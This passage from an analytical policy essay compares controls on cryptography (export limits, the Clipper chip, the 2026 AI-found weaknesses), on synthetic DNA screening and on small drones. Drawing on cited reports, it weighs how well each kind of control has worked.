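Since the NSA couldn't stop people from learning about cryptography, the length of the key became the main thing governments and companies argued about. A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. If the method has no flaw, an eavesdropper can do no better than try them all. Each added bit doubles the search. DES used 56-bit keys, and the export limit of the 1990s was 40 bits, so a search for a DES key took

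2⁵⁶ ÷ 2⁴⁰ = 2¹⁶ = 65,536

times as much work. Diffie and Landau estimate that in 1992 a personal computer could find a 40-bit key in about a month. The table applies the same speed to the other key lengths that came up in the American debate.

| Key length | Where it came up | Possible keys | Search time on the same computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Export limit, 1992 | 1.1 trillion | 1 month |
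| 56 bits | DES, 1977 | 72 quadrillion | About 5,500 years |
| 64 bits | International limit, 1998 | 18 quintillion | About 1.4 million years |
| 80 bits | Clipper chip, 1993 | 1.2 septillion | About 92 billion years |

These times make the longer keys look stronger than they are, since a serious attacker uses more than one computer. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three days.

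Although a 40-bit key could be broken, it was a real obstacle to mass surveillance. An agency that sifts the world's traffic must decide in a fraction of a second whether a message is worth recording. It would have needed about 2.6 million of those personal computers per message to find a 40-bit key in one second. Diffie and Landau point out that if even a few per cent of the world's messages had used such weak encryption, the NSA would have had great difficulty. The 40-bit limit kept selected messages readable, but the NSA also had an interest in keeping most messages unencrypted, and the burden of getting export licences helped with that.

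### How export licences weakened American products

American law treated most encryption products as munitions. An exporter needed an individual licence from the State Department, which took advice from the NSA. Goods with ordinary civilian uses fell under the Commerce Department, which was more lenient and considered what foreign suppliers could offer. A 1992 deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security let exporters get faster approval for products that used approved methods with keys of up to 40 bits.

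The government could defend the munitions label because nobody could separate military from civilian cryptography. A system good enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a top-secret message. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, cryptography has low distinguishability.

Export law does not apply to sales inside the United States, and the government never made a serious attempt to get Congress to restrict those. It didn't need to, because the export rules also weakened what Americans could buy, as Diffie and Landau explain. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it had to build products it could export. Security works properly only when engineers design it in from the start, which made it hard to add strong encryption later for domestic customers. Building two versions would have been expensive and would have shown foreign customers that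 they were getting the worse one. American companies dominated the world market for hardware and software, so their decisions determined what most people used.

Some companies made two versions of their products. In the mid-1990s Netscape offered a web browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and one with 40-bit keys to everyone else. To download the stronger version, users had to show that they were in the United States. Many Americans took the weaker one to avoid this small inconvenience, and so had less security than the law allowed them.

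### Forty years out of fifty

Diffie and Landau judge that export controls prevented the widespread use of cryptography for the first forty of the fifty years they were in force, until about 1990. Their judgement is more credible because they opposed the controls, Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography, and both worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems.

Their count is still generous. For about the first twenty-five years, almost nobody outside governments wanted encryption. They note that in 1950 the rules cost American companies little, because there were few foreign customers to lose. Weak demand can explain that early success. The controls did not face strong demand until the mid-1970s, when banks and computer companies started to buy encryption in quantity. By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used DES. That leaves about fifteen years in which the controls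 held despite willing buyers.

The controls delayed the use of strong encryption in those years, even though the DES standard was public and a competent programmer in any country could write a program from it. Ordinary people were much less likely to get strong encryption by default, as part of a telephone or an office program. Judging by web browsers, the delay for foreign customers was about six years. Browsers became popular around 1994, and American companies could not freely sell versions with strong encryption abroad until 2000. Some of the harm lasted longer. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many web servers and browsers into using the short keys designed for export.

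### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone with DES encryption. It was the first such product from a company that could sell it to a mass market, and if it succeeded, police might no longer be able to understand the calls they tapped. The White House responded on 16 April 1993 with the Clipper chip, which offered strong encryption but gave the government a way to decrypt calls. This is called key escrow, because someone other than the user holds a copy of the key.

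Every chip had its own permanent key, and two federal agencies each kept half of it. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary 80-bit key. The chip encrypted this temporary key with its permanent one and sent the result along with the call. Police with legal authority could record the call, get both halves of the permanent key from the agencies, recover the temporary key and listen. The encryption method, called Skipjack, was secret, so outside experts could not check it in the usual way.

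Almost everyone who sent the government written comments opposed the plan. The government adopted the standard in February 1994 anyway, but made it voluntary. A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could keep the strong encryption and disable the government's access. The chip checked the access data with a 16-bit checksum, so a user could try random values until one passed. That took about 65,536 attempts, or about 42 minutes on the device he tested.

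AT&T put Clipper into its telephone, and in 1995 the Defense Department ordered 750,000 cards that used the same encryption method, but few others wanted it. That year officials also offered companies easier approval to export products with keys of up to 64 bits if they built in escrow. This was a poor offer for companies whose foreign customers would have to trust whoever held the keys. Under export control, buyers had received weak encryption by default, and most had not noticed. Clipper depended on people choosing a product with an obvious drawback when they could easily choose something else.

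### Why the controls ended

The internet made the controls more damaging to business, because companies that wanted to sell online needed encryption to protect payments and wanted it in ordinary software all over the world. In 1996 a National Research Council panel reported that the benefits of wider use of encryption outweighed the harm, and that products with DES should be easy to export. Thirteen of the panel's sixteen experts had security clearances, many were former officials, and opponents of the controls had expected the panel to support the government. The Clinton administration did not change course at once, but members of Congress began to introduce bills to loosen the rules.

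American companies were also losing the dominance that had made the controls effective. European and Asian competitors were growing, and programmers increasingly published software as open source, with code that anyone could read and change. If an open-source American operating system was exported without encryption, foreigners could add it themselves, which was much harder when the code was secret. An open-source project might also have contributors in a dozen countries and no manufacturer to whom the government could refuse a licence.

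The government also never claimed it could stop the export of source code on paper, since printed books have strong protection as free speech. In 1997, supporters of the email encryption program Pretty Good Privacy shipped its source code out of the United States as books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the distinction between paper and electronic code in court. He wanted to publish an encryption method online and argued that the licence requirement violated his right to free speech. He won in the district court and again in 1999 in the federal appeals court, which then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel of judges could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place, because the government changed its rules and asked the court to declare the case moot. The case therefore did not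 overturn the controls, but it gave the government a reason to change them before the Supreme Court could strike them down.

The administration's best hope was to persuade other countries to adopt the same limits. In 1998 it got the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries that coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods, to exempt mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. This implied that members would restrict anything stronger, which several had not done before. Evidence then emerged that Echelon, an American and British interception network, might be spying on European companies. Diffie and Landau describe how European governments that had disagreed about encryption now united against American eavesdropping. They were unlikely to keep their own companies' encryption weak to help a country they suspected of spying on those companies.

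On 16 September 1999, Vice President Al Gore announced that the government would relax the export controls. A bill to do so was on its way to a vote in the House of Representatives, and Gore, who was running for president, needed support from Silicon Valley. Under the rules of 14 January 2000, companies could freely export retail products with keys of any length. They could also sell specialised products to foreign companies, but still needed permission to sell them to foreign governments. In June the European Union ended controls on trade among its members and close partners, and the United States matched this in July. The NSA approved both American changes. The remaining restrictions still covered equipment for national communications networks, which were the agency's main targets.

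These pressures all grew in the same few years, so it is hard to say which was decisive. Foreign competition and open-source software made the controls less effective, and online commerce made them more expensive. The armed forces also wanted change, because they were trying to save money by buying commercial software and needed it to be secure. By 1999 the policy had few supporters outside the intelligence agencies and the police.

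### Counting encryption products

Industry often argued against the controls by pointing to the number of encryption products made abroad. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 in 35 countries outside the United States. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the count when American officials were again asking for access to encrypted data. It found 865 products from 55 countries, including 546 (63 per cent) from outside the United States.

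Schneier and colleagues say the earlier survey showed that export controls on encryption products "did nothing to reduce their availability around the world". A count of products can't establish that, because it contains no estimate of how many there would have been without the controls. It also leaves out how many people used each product, so a messaging service with a billion users counts the same as a program nobody downloaded. Many products share the same underlying code, so a single flaw or government order can affect dozens of them. The number of foreign products fell from 805 in the 1999 survey to 546 in the 2016 one, but the surveys had different authors and methods, so the drop is not good evidence that less encryption was available abroad in 2016.

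The counts do show that a determined buyer had alternatives. This weakens a policy aimed at spies or organised criminals, who have a reason to look for a good product. It matters less for a policy aimed at everyone else, because most people use the encryption that comes with their phone or with one of a few messaging apps, and Apple and Google supply the operating systems of nearly all smartphones. Use is therefore far more concentrated than it would be if the 865 products had equal shares, which would give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of about 12, close to the minimum.

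British and European officials have recently put pressure on those few companies. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to files that customers had stored with Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that leaves the keys with the customer. Apple had no keys to hand over, and in February it stopped offering the setting in Britain. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, said Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but in October newspapers reported a new order that covered only British users.

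In the European Union, the Commission proposed a law in 2022 that could have forced messaging services to scan private messages, including encrypted ones, for images of child sexual abuse. Member governments argued about it for three years and in November 2025 agreed on a position without compulsory scanning. The Commission still wants the police to have access, and in 2025 it promised a technology roadmap on encryption for 2026. In both places the dispute is now about who can read the data that large companies carry. Neither government is trying to keep strong encryption out of the country, and someone who distrusts Apple can still install a foreign program.

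### The weaknesses that AI companies found

In late 2026 the US government again restrained research, this time into ways of breaking encryption. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates. They say the public faces no immediate threat. The weaknesses do not affect the government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand future quantum computers.

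Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected methods or explained whether the attacks defeat them or only weaken them (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), thinks that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common form of public-key cryptography, are probably "broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He inferred this largely from the NSA's advice about which methods to replace.

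Cryptographers call a system "broken" when an attack takes less work than its designers promised, even if the attack is still impractical. The best published attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If a new one took 2¹⁰⁰, the curve would count as broken, but the attack would still take about 18 trillion times as many steps as trying every possible DES key.

The NSA seems to have had more success with the AI companies than it had with universities in the 1970s. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately discussing their progress with the government since the summer, and that officials asked them to pause. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, all three did, and Anthropic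 had held off since October and Google since November. The NSA has also proposed that people in the industry need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and that the agency see any significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them.

If those reports are right, a few telephone calls achieved what the NSA could not get from the American Council on Education. The difference is who does the research. Hellman's group needed little more than paper and a university that would support them. The new discoveries came from models that only a few companies can build, and those companies want good relations with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said publicly that the government was right to make these decisions. What Anthropic publishes also depends on what is at stake. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic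 weaknesses*, published earlier in 2026, openly described two AI-found attacks because neither affected any system in use.

Several experts doubt that a pause will help for long. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, calls the restrictions unwise and expects them to fail. He told Reuters that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". The mathematician Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that companies should be careful about what they disclose, but she does not want them to slow their research, because adversaries could make the same discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the same argument, want to continue their own work.

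### How long a discovery can stay secret

Two companies made such discoveries separately, which is a reason to expect a third to do so. The evidence is limited because the companies have not said that they found the same weakness. They also had similar models, large amounts of computing power and staff looking for this kind of problem, so their success is much better evidence of what a similar laboratory could do than of what an ordinary university department or a small intelligence agency could.

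A discovery is much less likely to stay secret when many outside teams are capable of making it. Suppose that each outside team has a 20 per cent chance of making the discovery in any one year, independently of the others. With two such teams, the chance that the secret survives the year is 0.8², or 64 per cent. With ten, it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. The 20 per cent figure is invented, and the real chance would rise as models improve. A pause at American companies would not reduce the number of foreign teams.

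In a few earlier cases, secret and public researchers made the same discovery in cryptography, and historians can date both. Clifford Cocks of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, worked out a practical form of public-key cryptography in 1973. Three researchers at MIT published essentially the same method in 1977, although GCHQ did not reveal its own until 1997. IBM's designers knew by 1974 of a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis and strengthened DES against it, but they kept the attack secret after consulting the NSA. Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990. Public researchers therefore took four years to reach the same result in one case and sixteen in the other, at a time when few people outside government worked on cryptography.

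The gap is likely to be shorter now. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones, and said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. A Chinese company could take longer than 90 days to find these particular weaknesses, because it would have to look for them and the American companies' unreleased models may be further ahead. Outsiders can't tell whether a government has already found such an attack, because it would have good reason to hide it. Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA knew about the weaknesses before the AI companies did.

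Warning users which methods to abandon can also show rivals where to search, as Valsorda's reading of the NSA's advice suggests. Officials evidently thought this worth the risk, since the secret only has to last until people have replaced the weak methods. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027, and much of the internet will take longer. The NSA warns that adversaries are recording encrypted traffic now to read it when they can, and a new standard cannot protect messages they have already copied.

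## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

In the 1970s, biologists voluntarily paused some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Nobody knew whether such bacteria could escape and spread disease.

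The pause lasted about seven months, and Berg later said that laboratories everywhere observed it. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk, and that a few experiments should still wait. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into guidelines for the researchers it funded. It began to relax them within three years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

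Few laboratories could do these experiments in 1974, and most of the American ones relied on the National Institutes of Health for money. The scientists reviewed each other's papers and grant applications, so anyone who broke the pause could hardly have published the result. They also depended on each other for materials. Stanley Cohen, who had made one of the first useful carriers for foreign DNA, asked laboratories that wanted it to promise not to use it for hazardous experiments or pass it on. Scientists gave up little by waiting, since everyone expected a decision within months and no company was yet selling anything made this way.

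Researchers found it harder to comply with the rules on recombinant DNA once they were competing for valuable results. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing one at Harvard to copy the insulin gene, and it used a carrier that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. The team destroyed the copies and repeated the work with an approved carrier. By then Genentech had already been founded to sell the products of recombinant DNA. Today thousands of laboratories buy synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, so a promise among colleagues would cover few of the people whose conduct matters. Controls have instead focused on the suppliers.

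### How a supplier checks an order

A researcher who needs a gene submits its sequence, written in the four letters that stand for DNA's bases, through a supplier's website. The supplier makes short strands of DNA, joins them to the required length, checks the result and ships it. Most customers use the DNA to develop medicines or crops, or to study how cells work. The same service could supply parts of a virus, and viral genomes can be short. The human genome has 3 billion bases, while IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from a think tank that campaigns for compulsory screening, gives about 30,000 for the virus that causes Covid-19.

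A supplier of synthetic DNA learns who the customer is and what they want to make. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of genes from dangerous pathogens and toxins. A specialist reviews any match, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones and vaccine developers have good reasons to order genes from dangerous ones. According to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, recent standards agree that suppliers should verify every customer's identity, but should check legitimacy and intended use only when an order includes a "sequence of concern", one that could help someone build a dangerous agent. The supplier can refuse a suspicious order and report it to the police. Cloud-computing companies could make similar checks on customers who rent large amounts of processing power.

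In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, an order for DNA is much more distinguishable than an enrichment plant or an encryption program, because the sequence describes the product. Checking the order also reveals almost no information that the supplier didn't already have. Screening is meant to delay only people with no legitimate reason to order a dangerous sequence, so everyone else can buy DNA much as before.

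### Rules, and whom they bind

Concern about sales of synthetic DNA grew in 2006, when a *Guardian* reporter bought a fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat. In 2009 five large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). This made it harder for a customer refused by one member to buy from another. Governments later added their own rules, most of them voluntary.

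| Rule | Whom it addresses | Binding at the end of 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Industry consortium's protocol, 2009 | Member companies | No |
| US guidance, 2010, broadened in 2023 | Suppliers, and from 2023 also customers | No |
| US framework, 2024 | Researchers with federal funding | Replaced in 2026 |
| US national policy, November 2026 | Researchers with federal funding | Yes, in stages until October 2027 |
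| UK guidance, October 2024 | Suppliers and users | No |
| EU Biotech Act, proposed December 2025 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Not yet law |

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) drafted its *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* in 2009 for companies that sell double-stranded DNA, the usual form of a gene, and issued the final version in October 2010. By 2023 it had fallen behind the technology. The Federal Register notice of the new guidance (2023) explains that laboratories can convert one type of genetic material into another, and that many now have machines to make their own. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* confirms that suppliers had no enforceable duty to follow any of this guidance.

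Other laws do bind suppliers, but more narrowly. American companies may not sell certain regulated sequences to unauthorised people, whoever is paying. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* explains that export controls are the main enforcement tool in most jurisdictions. These controls penalise a company only for shipping dangerous material abroad without a licence.

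The White House's 2024 framework used federal research funding to press suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) said it would "encourage" suppliers to screen, but ASPR's *OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes buying from suppliers that screen as a condition of receiving federal money for life sciences research. A supplier that did not screen would therefore lose those customers. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, suppliers were to screen orders of 200 bases or more from 26 April 2025 and orders of 50 or more from October 2026.

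On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace the federal framework for screening synthetic DNA orders within 90 days. The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening appeared 18 months later, on 5 November 2026. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, suppliers previously vouched for themselves, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now test the screening services they use. Suppliers must submit every order of 50 bases or more to one of these services, check the customer and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who buys from a supplier that doesn't meet these requirements can lose federal funding for up to five years.

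The policy binds anyone who takes federal money, but not suppliers that sell only to private customers. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens receives no federal funding. Officials are supposed to encourage wider use of the rules, but NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that the policy includes no way to bring this about. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the private market. NTI supports such a law and hopes for one early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. A future president could also rewrite the policy, and NIST's part of it depends on funding. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford doubts NIST will get enough money to do so much work in so little time.

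In Britain, DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) "sets baseline expectations" for everyone who supplies, uses or transfers synthetic DNA. It is more detailed than the American guidance in places. For example, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains that suppliers should ask customers to update their information every 18 months. But the British guidance has no penalties and does not make compliance a condition of funding. IFP reports that the British government now treats compulsory screening as a priority.

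The European Union had no law on these purchases in June 2026, according to Euronews (2026). The European Commission's proposal would be the strictest of the three, covering private sales and allowing fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's annual global revenue. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. They find no national screening policy in China or India, although big Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the industry consortium and say they screen.

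### Prices and suppliers

Microbiologists first built a poliovirus genome from scratch in 2002, which IFP says cost $300,000. The equivalent DNA now costs less than $1,000. The genome has about 7,500 bases, so the cost per base fell from about $40 to about 13 cents. This comparison probably exaggerates the drop, since the $300,000 appears to cover a whole research project and the $1,000 only materials. But catalogue prices also fell, from several dollars per base in the early 2000s to under ten cents by the late 2010s.

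Cheaper DNA makes screening relatively more expensive, because the cost of checking a customer doesn't fall with the price of the order. IFP says free software can check sequences, while a human reviewer costs $14.04 per customer. It cites a study in which AI assistance cut that to $1.18 with equal or better accuracy. Even a small cost matters to a supplier whose competitors don't pay it. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* says more generally that companies bear the cost of screening while everyone benefits. This helps explain why large suppliers have asked for compulsory rules. Such rules could also burden their smaller rivals, although AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that cheap screening tools make this unlikely.

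AEI calls the market competitive and fragmented, whereas IFP calls it concentrated. Both descriptions are reasonable, because there are many firms but few countries. IFP counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, with 33 per cent of them in China, 25 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in the EU. If all 200 firms were the same size, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index would be only 200 × 0.5² = 50. The real figure must be higher, since a few firms such as Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and GenScript are much larger than the rest. It is hard to calculate because not all of them publish their DNA sales. Integrated DNA Technologies, for example, belongs to the conglomerate Danaher, which doesn't report them separately. Treating the EU as one jurisdiction, the index by government is at least

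33² + 25² + 11² = 1,089 + 625 + 121 = 1,835

This figure is just above the level that American competition authorities call highly concentrated. It is based on the number of companies rather than their sales. Using sales would give the United States more weight, since AEI puts its share of the world market at 55 per cent. A handful of governments could therefore regulate most of the supply, but the suppliers would struggle to keep out a rival that refused to screen.

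American buyers also have influence abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that these buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of world purchases. IFP spoke to a German supplier that adopted better screening software so that its customers could qualify for American research grants. It is less certain how much of the world market the new policy reaches, since pharmaceutical companies are among the biggest buyers and many of their purchases involve no federal money.

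### Tests of suppliers and their software

NTI estimates, in an undated figure, that consortium members have about 80 per cent of the world market, and infers that about one order in five goes unscreened. That fraction could be lower because some companies outside the consortium also screen, but membership does not guarantee that a company screens well. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, the head of one supplier calls the industry's arrangement useful but "largely an honor system".

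The best-known test suggests that checks were often weak. With FBI approval, MIT researchers ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. A supplier may lawfully sell such a fragment to a customer it trusts, so we can't tell from the result how many suppliers failed to check. IFP acknowledges that the methods of such tests are disputed, but says several unpublished studies involving industry and government also found screening inadequate across the industry. IFP's writers received a short fragment of the Ebola genome at a shared office without being asked any questions.

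*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested whether AI could redesign a dangerous protein so that screening software no longer recognised its gene. The researchers used freely available design programs to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran the sequences through four screening tools. Two tools did fairly well, one gave mixed results, and one missed more than three-quarters of the variants. The researchers warned the tools' makers before publishing, and three of the four tools were updated. Afterwards the tools detected on average about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work.

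The researchers worked entirely on computers, without making the proteins, and judged which were likely to work by how closely their predicted structures resembled the originals. Many of the variants would probably have been harmless, so not every missed sequence was a threat. The 97 per cent figure, though, applies only to the design programs of that time. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four updated tools on short fragments of redesigned proteins. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 bases, the threshold in the new American policy, and the other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz still thinks screeners urgently need methods that do not rely on resemblance to a known sequence. AI design tools make dangerous sequences harder to distinguish from harmless ones, so the makers of screening software have to keep updating it.

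### Machines in the buyer's own laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. Prices range from roughly $10,000 for small machines to well over $100,000. Nobody seems to have a reliable count of how many are in use, though the 2023 American guidance described them as increasingly common. Most make short strands, up to about 200 bases, which the user must then join into genes and correct for errors. IFP says commercial gene-length DNA is hard to replicate at home, because low error rates require sophisticated chemistry and quality control. This gives commercial suppliers an advantage that will shrink as the machines improve.

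Regulators have started with the makers of benchtop synthesis machines. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* describes the 2023 guidance, which recommended that only authorised people have access and that someone keep records of what the machines print. Under the much stricter 2026 policy, a new machine sold to a federally funded laboratory may run only jobs that a verified screening service has authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. Many machines also need chemical cartridges from their manufacturer, so the manufacturer can keep some control after the sale.

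The policy does not cover machines already in laboratories. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 quotes, worries about these machines because manufacturers may offer to replace them or buy them back but don't have to. A synthesiser can last for many years, so this gap will remain for some time after every new machine has a lock. IFP says that nobody in the world works full-time on making benchtop machines secure.

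### Whether one unscreened supplier is enough

IFP argues that screening is worthwhile even though a malicious buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't check. With its partners, it assessed more than 200 other points at which someone might interrupt the making of a biological weapon, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. They argue that almost every route to an engineered pandemic pathogen requires it, and that a seller can't tell from an order for pipettes what the buyer plans to do. They also built a model with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande to estimate how much partial screening helps. In the model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10 to 20 per cent made little difference, but the benefit rose quickly above 50 or 60 per cent. IFP has set a target of more than 80 per cent.

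How well screening works depends on what the buyer knows. Suppose that 80 per cent of suppliers screen and that each of them catches a dangerous order 90 per cent of the time. If a buyer picks a supplier at random, the supplier has a 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent chance of catching the order, but a buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen can order from one of them and avoid screening altogether. IFP therefore wants buyers to stay uncertain and warns against publishing lists of companies that screen. Such lists are part of the new American policy, because researchers need to know where they are allowed to buy. A law covering every supplier in the country would largely remove this conflict, since a company's absence from the list would no longer suggest that it sells without checks.

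IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped police recover stolen cars. Thefts fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which. The comparison supports the idea that uncertainty deters people, but not the 80 per cent target, because coverage as low as LoJack's has almost no benefit in IFP's own model. A small risk also adds up for a professional car thief, who steals repeatedly, whereas someone planning an attack may need to succeed only once. The model's results depend heavily on how easily such a person is deterred, and there is no good data on that. IFP says nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

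The share of suppliers that screen also differs from their share of sales. The consortium may already account for 80 per cent of sales while many small suppliers remain outside it, and IFP's target counts companies. For a buyer trying to avoid checks, the number of companies that don't screen matters more than how much they sell, so the policy can cover most of the market and still leave that buyer plenty of choice. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, another of the experts 王 quotes, adds that a buyer could divide an order among suppliers that each see only part of it. He still welcomes the policy and thinks it will make misuse harder.

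### What laboratory skill adds

Turning synthetic DNA into a working pathogen is difficult, and turning it into a weapon is harder still. As with centrifuges, much of the skill comes from practice. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus. Of those with AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

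On this evidence, lack of skill stops far more people than screening does. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and the group with AI succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically clear either. IFP expects AI to let many more people carry out advanced laboratory work. If it does, screening will matter more, because it will increasingly have to stop people who are now held back by inexperience.

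Screening is less likely to stop skilled people, because those most able to misuse synthetic DNA are also the most likely to find a substitute for it. Gronvall points out that there are many ways to modify DNA without ordering it from a supplier. Esvelt mainly hopes to obstruct people working alone who can do the biology but lack the resources of a state. A government with its own laboratories could avoid screening by making the DNA itself.

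## Controls on small drones

Small drones are cheap electric aircraft that people buy ready to fly or assemble from commercial parts. Most have four propellers and weigh a few kilograms at most. The same drone can inspect a roof or correct artillery fire, and buyers rarely have to declare what they will use it for. The best-known military type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers using video from its camera, usually into a target. An FPV drone costs roughly $300 to $500, while an ordinary artillery shell costs several thousand dollars.

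DJI, based in Shenzhen, has dominated the consumer drone market since the mid-2010s, and common estimates give it 70 per cent or more of world sales. A news report, *US tentatively decides to ban imports of some military-grade drones* (2026), puts its share of the American market at more than half. A 70 per cent share alone gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of at least 4,900, well above the figure for uranium enrichment. Chinese factories also make over 90 per cent of the rare-earth magnets in small electric motors and more than three-quarters of lithium-ion battery cells. Despite this concentration, Islamic State was flying small drones over Mosul by 2016, and Russia and Ukraine now use millions a year.

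### Export rules written for missiles

In 1987 seven governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It also applies to drones, which it sorts by range and payload into two categories, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explains. Category I aircraft can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and members are supposed to refuse almost all sales. Category II aircraft have the range but not the payload, and members decide case by case. A first-person-view (FPV) drone carries a kilogram or two for perhaps 20 kilometres, far below the thresholds for both categories. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* calls the regime "gravely out of date" because its strictest category includes large drones that pose no nuclear threat.

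The Wassenaar Arrangement, the group that had limited encryption exports, set lower thresholds. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the American version applied to drones that could fly out of the operator's sight and either stay up for an hour or more, or stay up for 30 to 60 minutes and take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 kilometres an hour. The EU adopted similar criteria in December 2015, LexBlog reports. Another law firm, Steptoe, says that most commercial drones fell under the American rule. Most FPVs did not, because their batteries last well under half an hour. China, the main exporter, belongs to neither group.

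The United States has since relaxed its own rule. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs American export controls, let companies sell commercial drones with less than an hour's endurance to most Wassenaar members without a licence, citing "broad foreign availability". In August it raised the endurance threshold to three hours and dropped the wind test. Blocking American sales of quadcopters does little to restrict access when buyers can get cheaper ones from China.

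### Registration, remote identification and no-fly software

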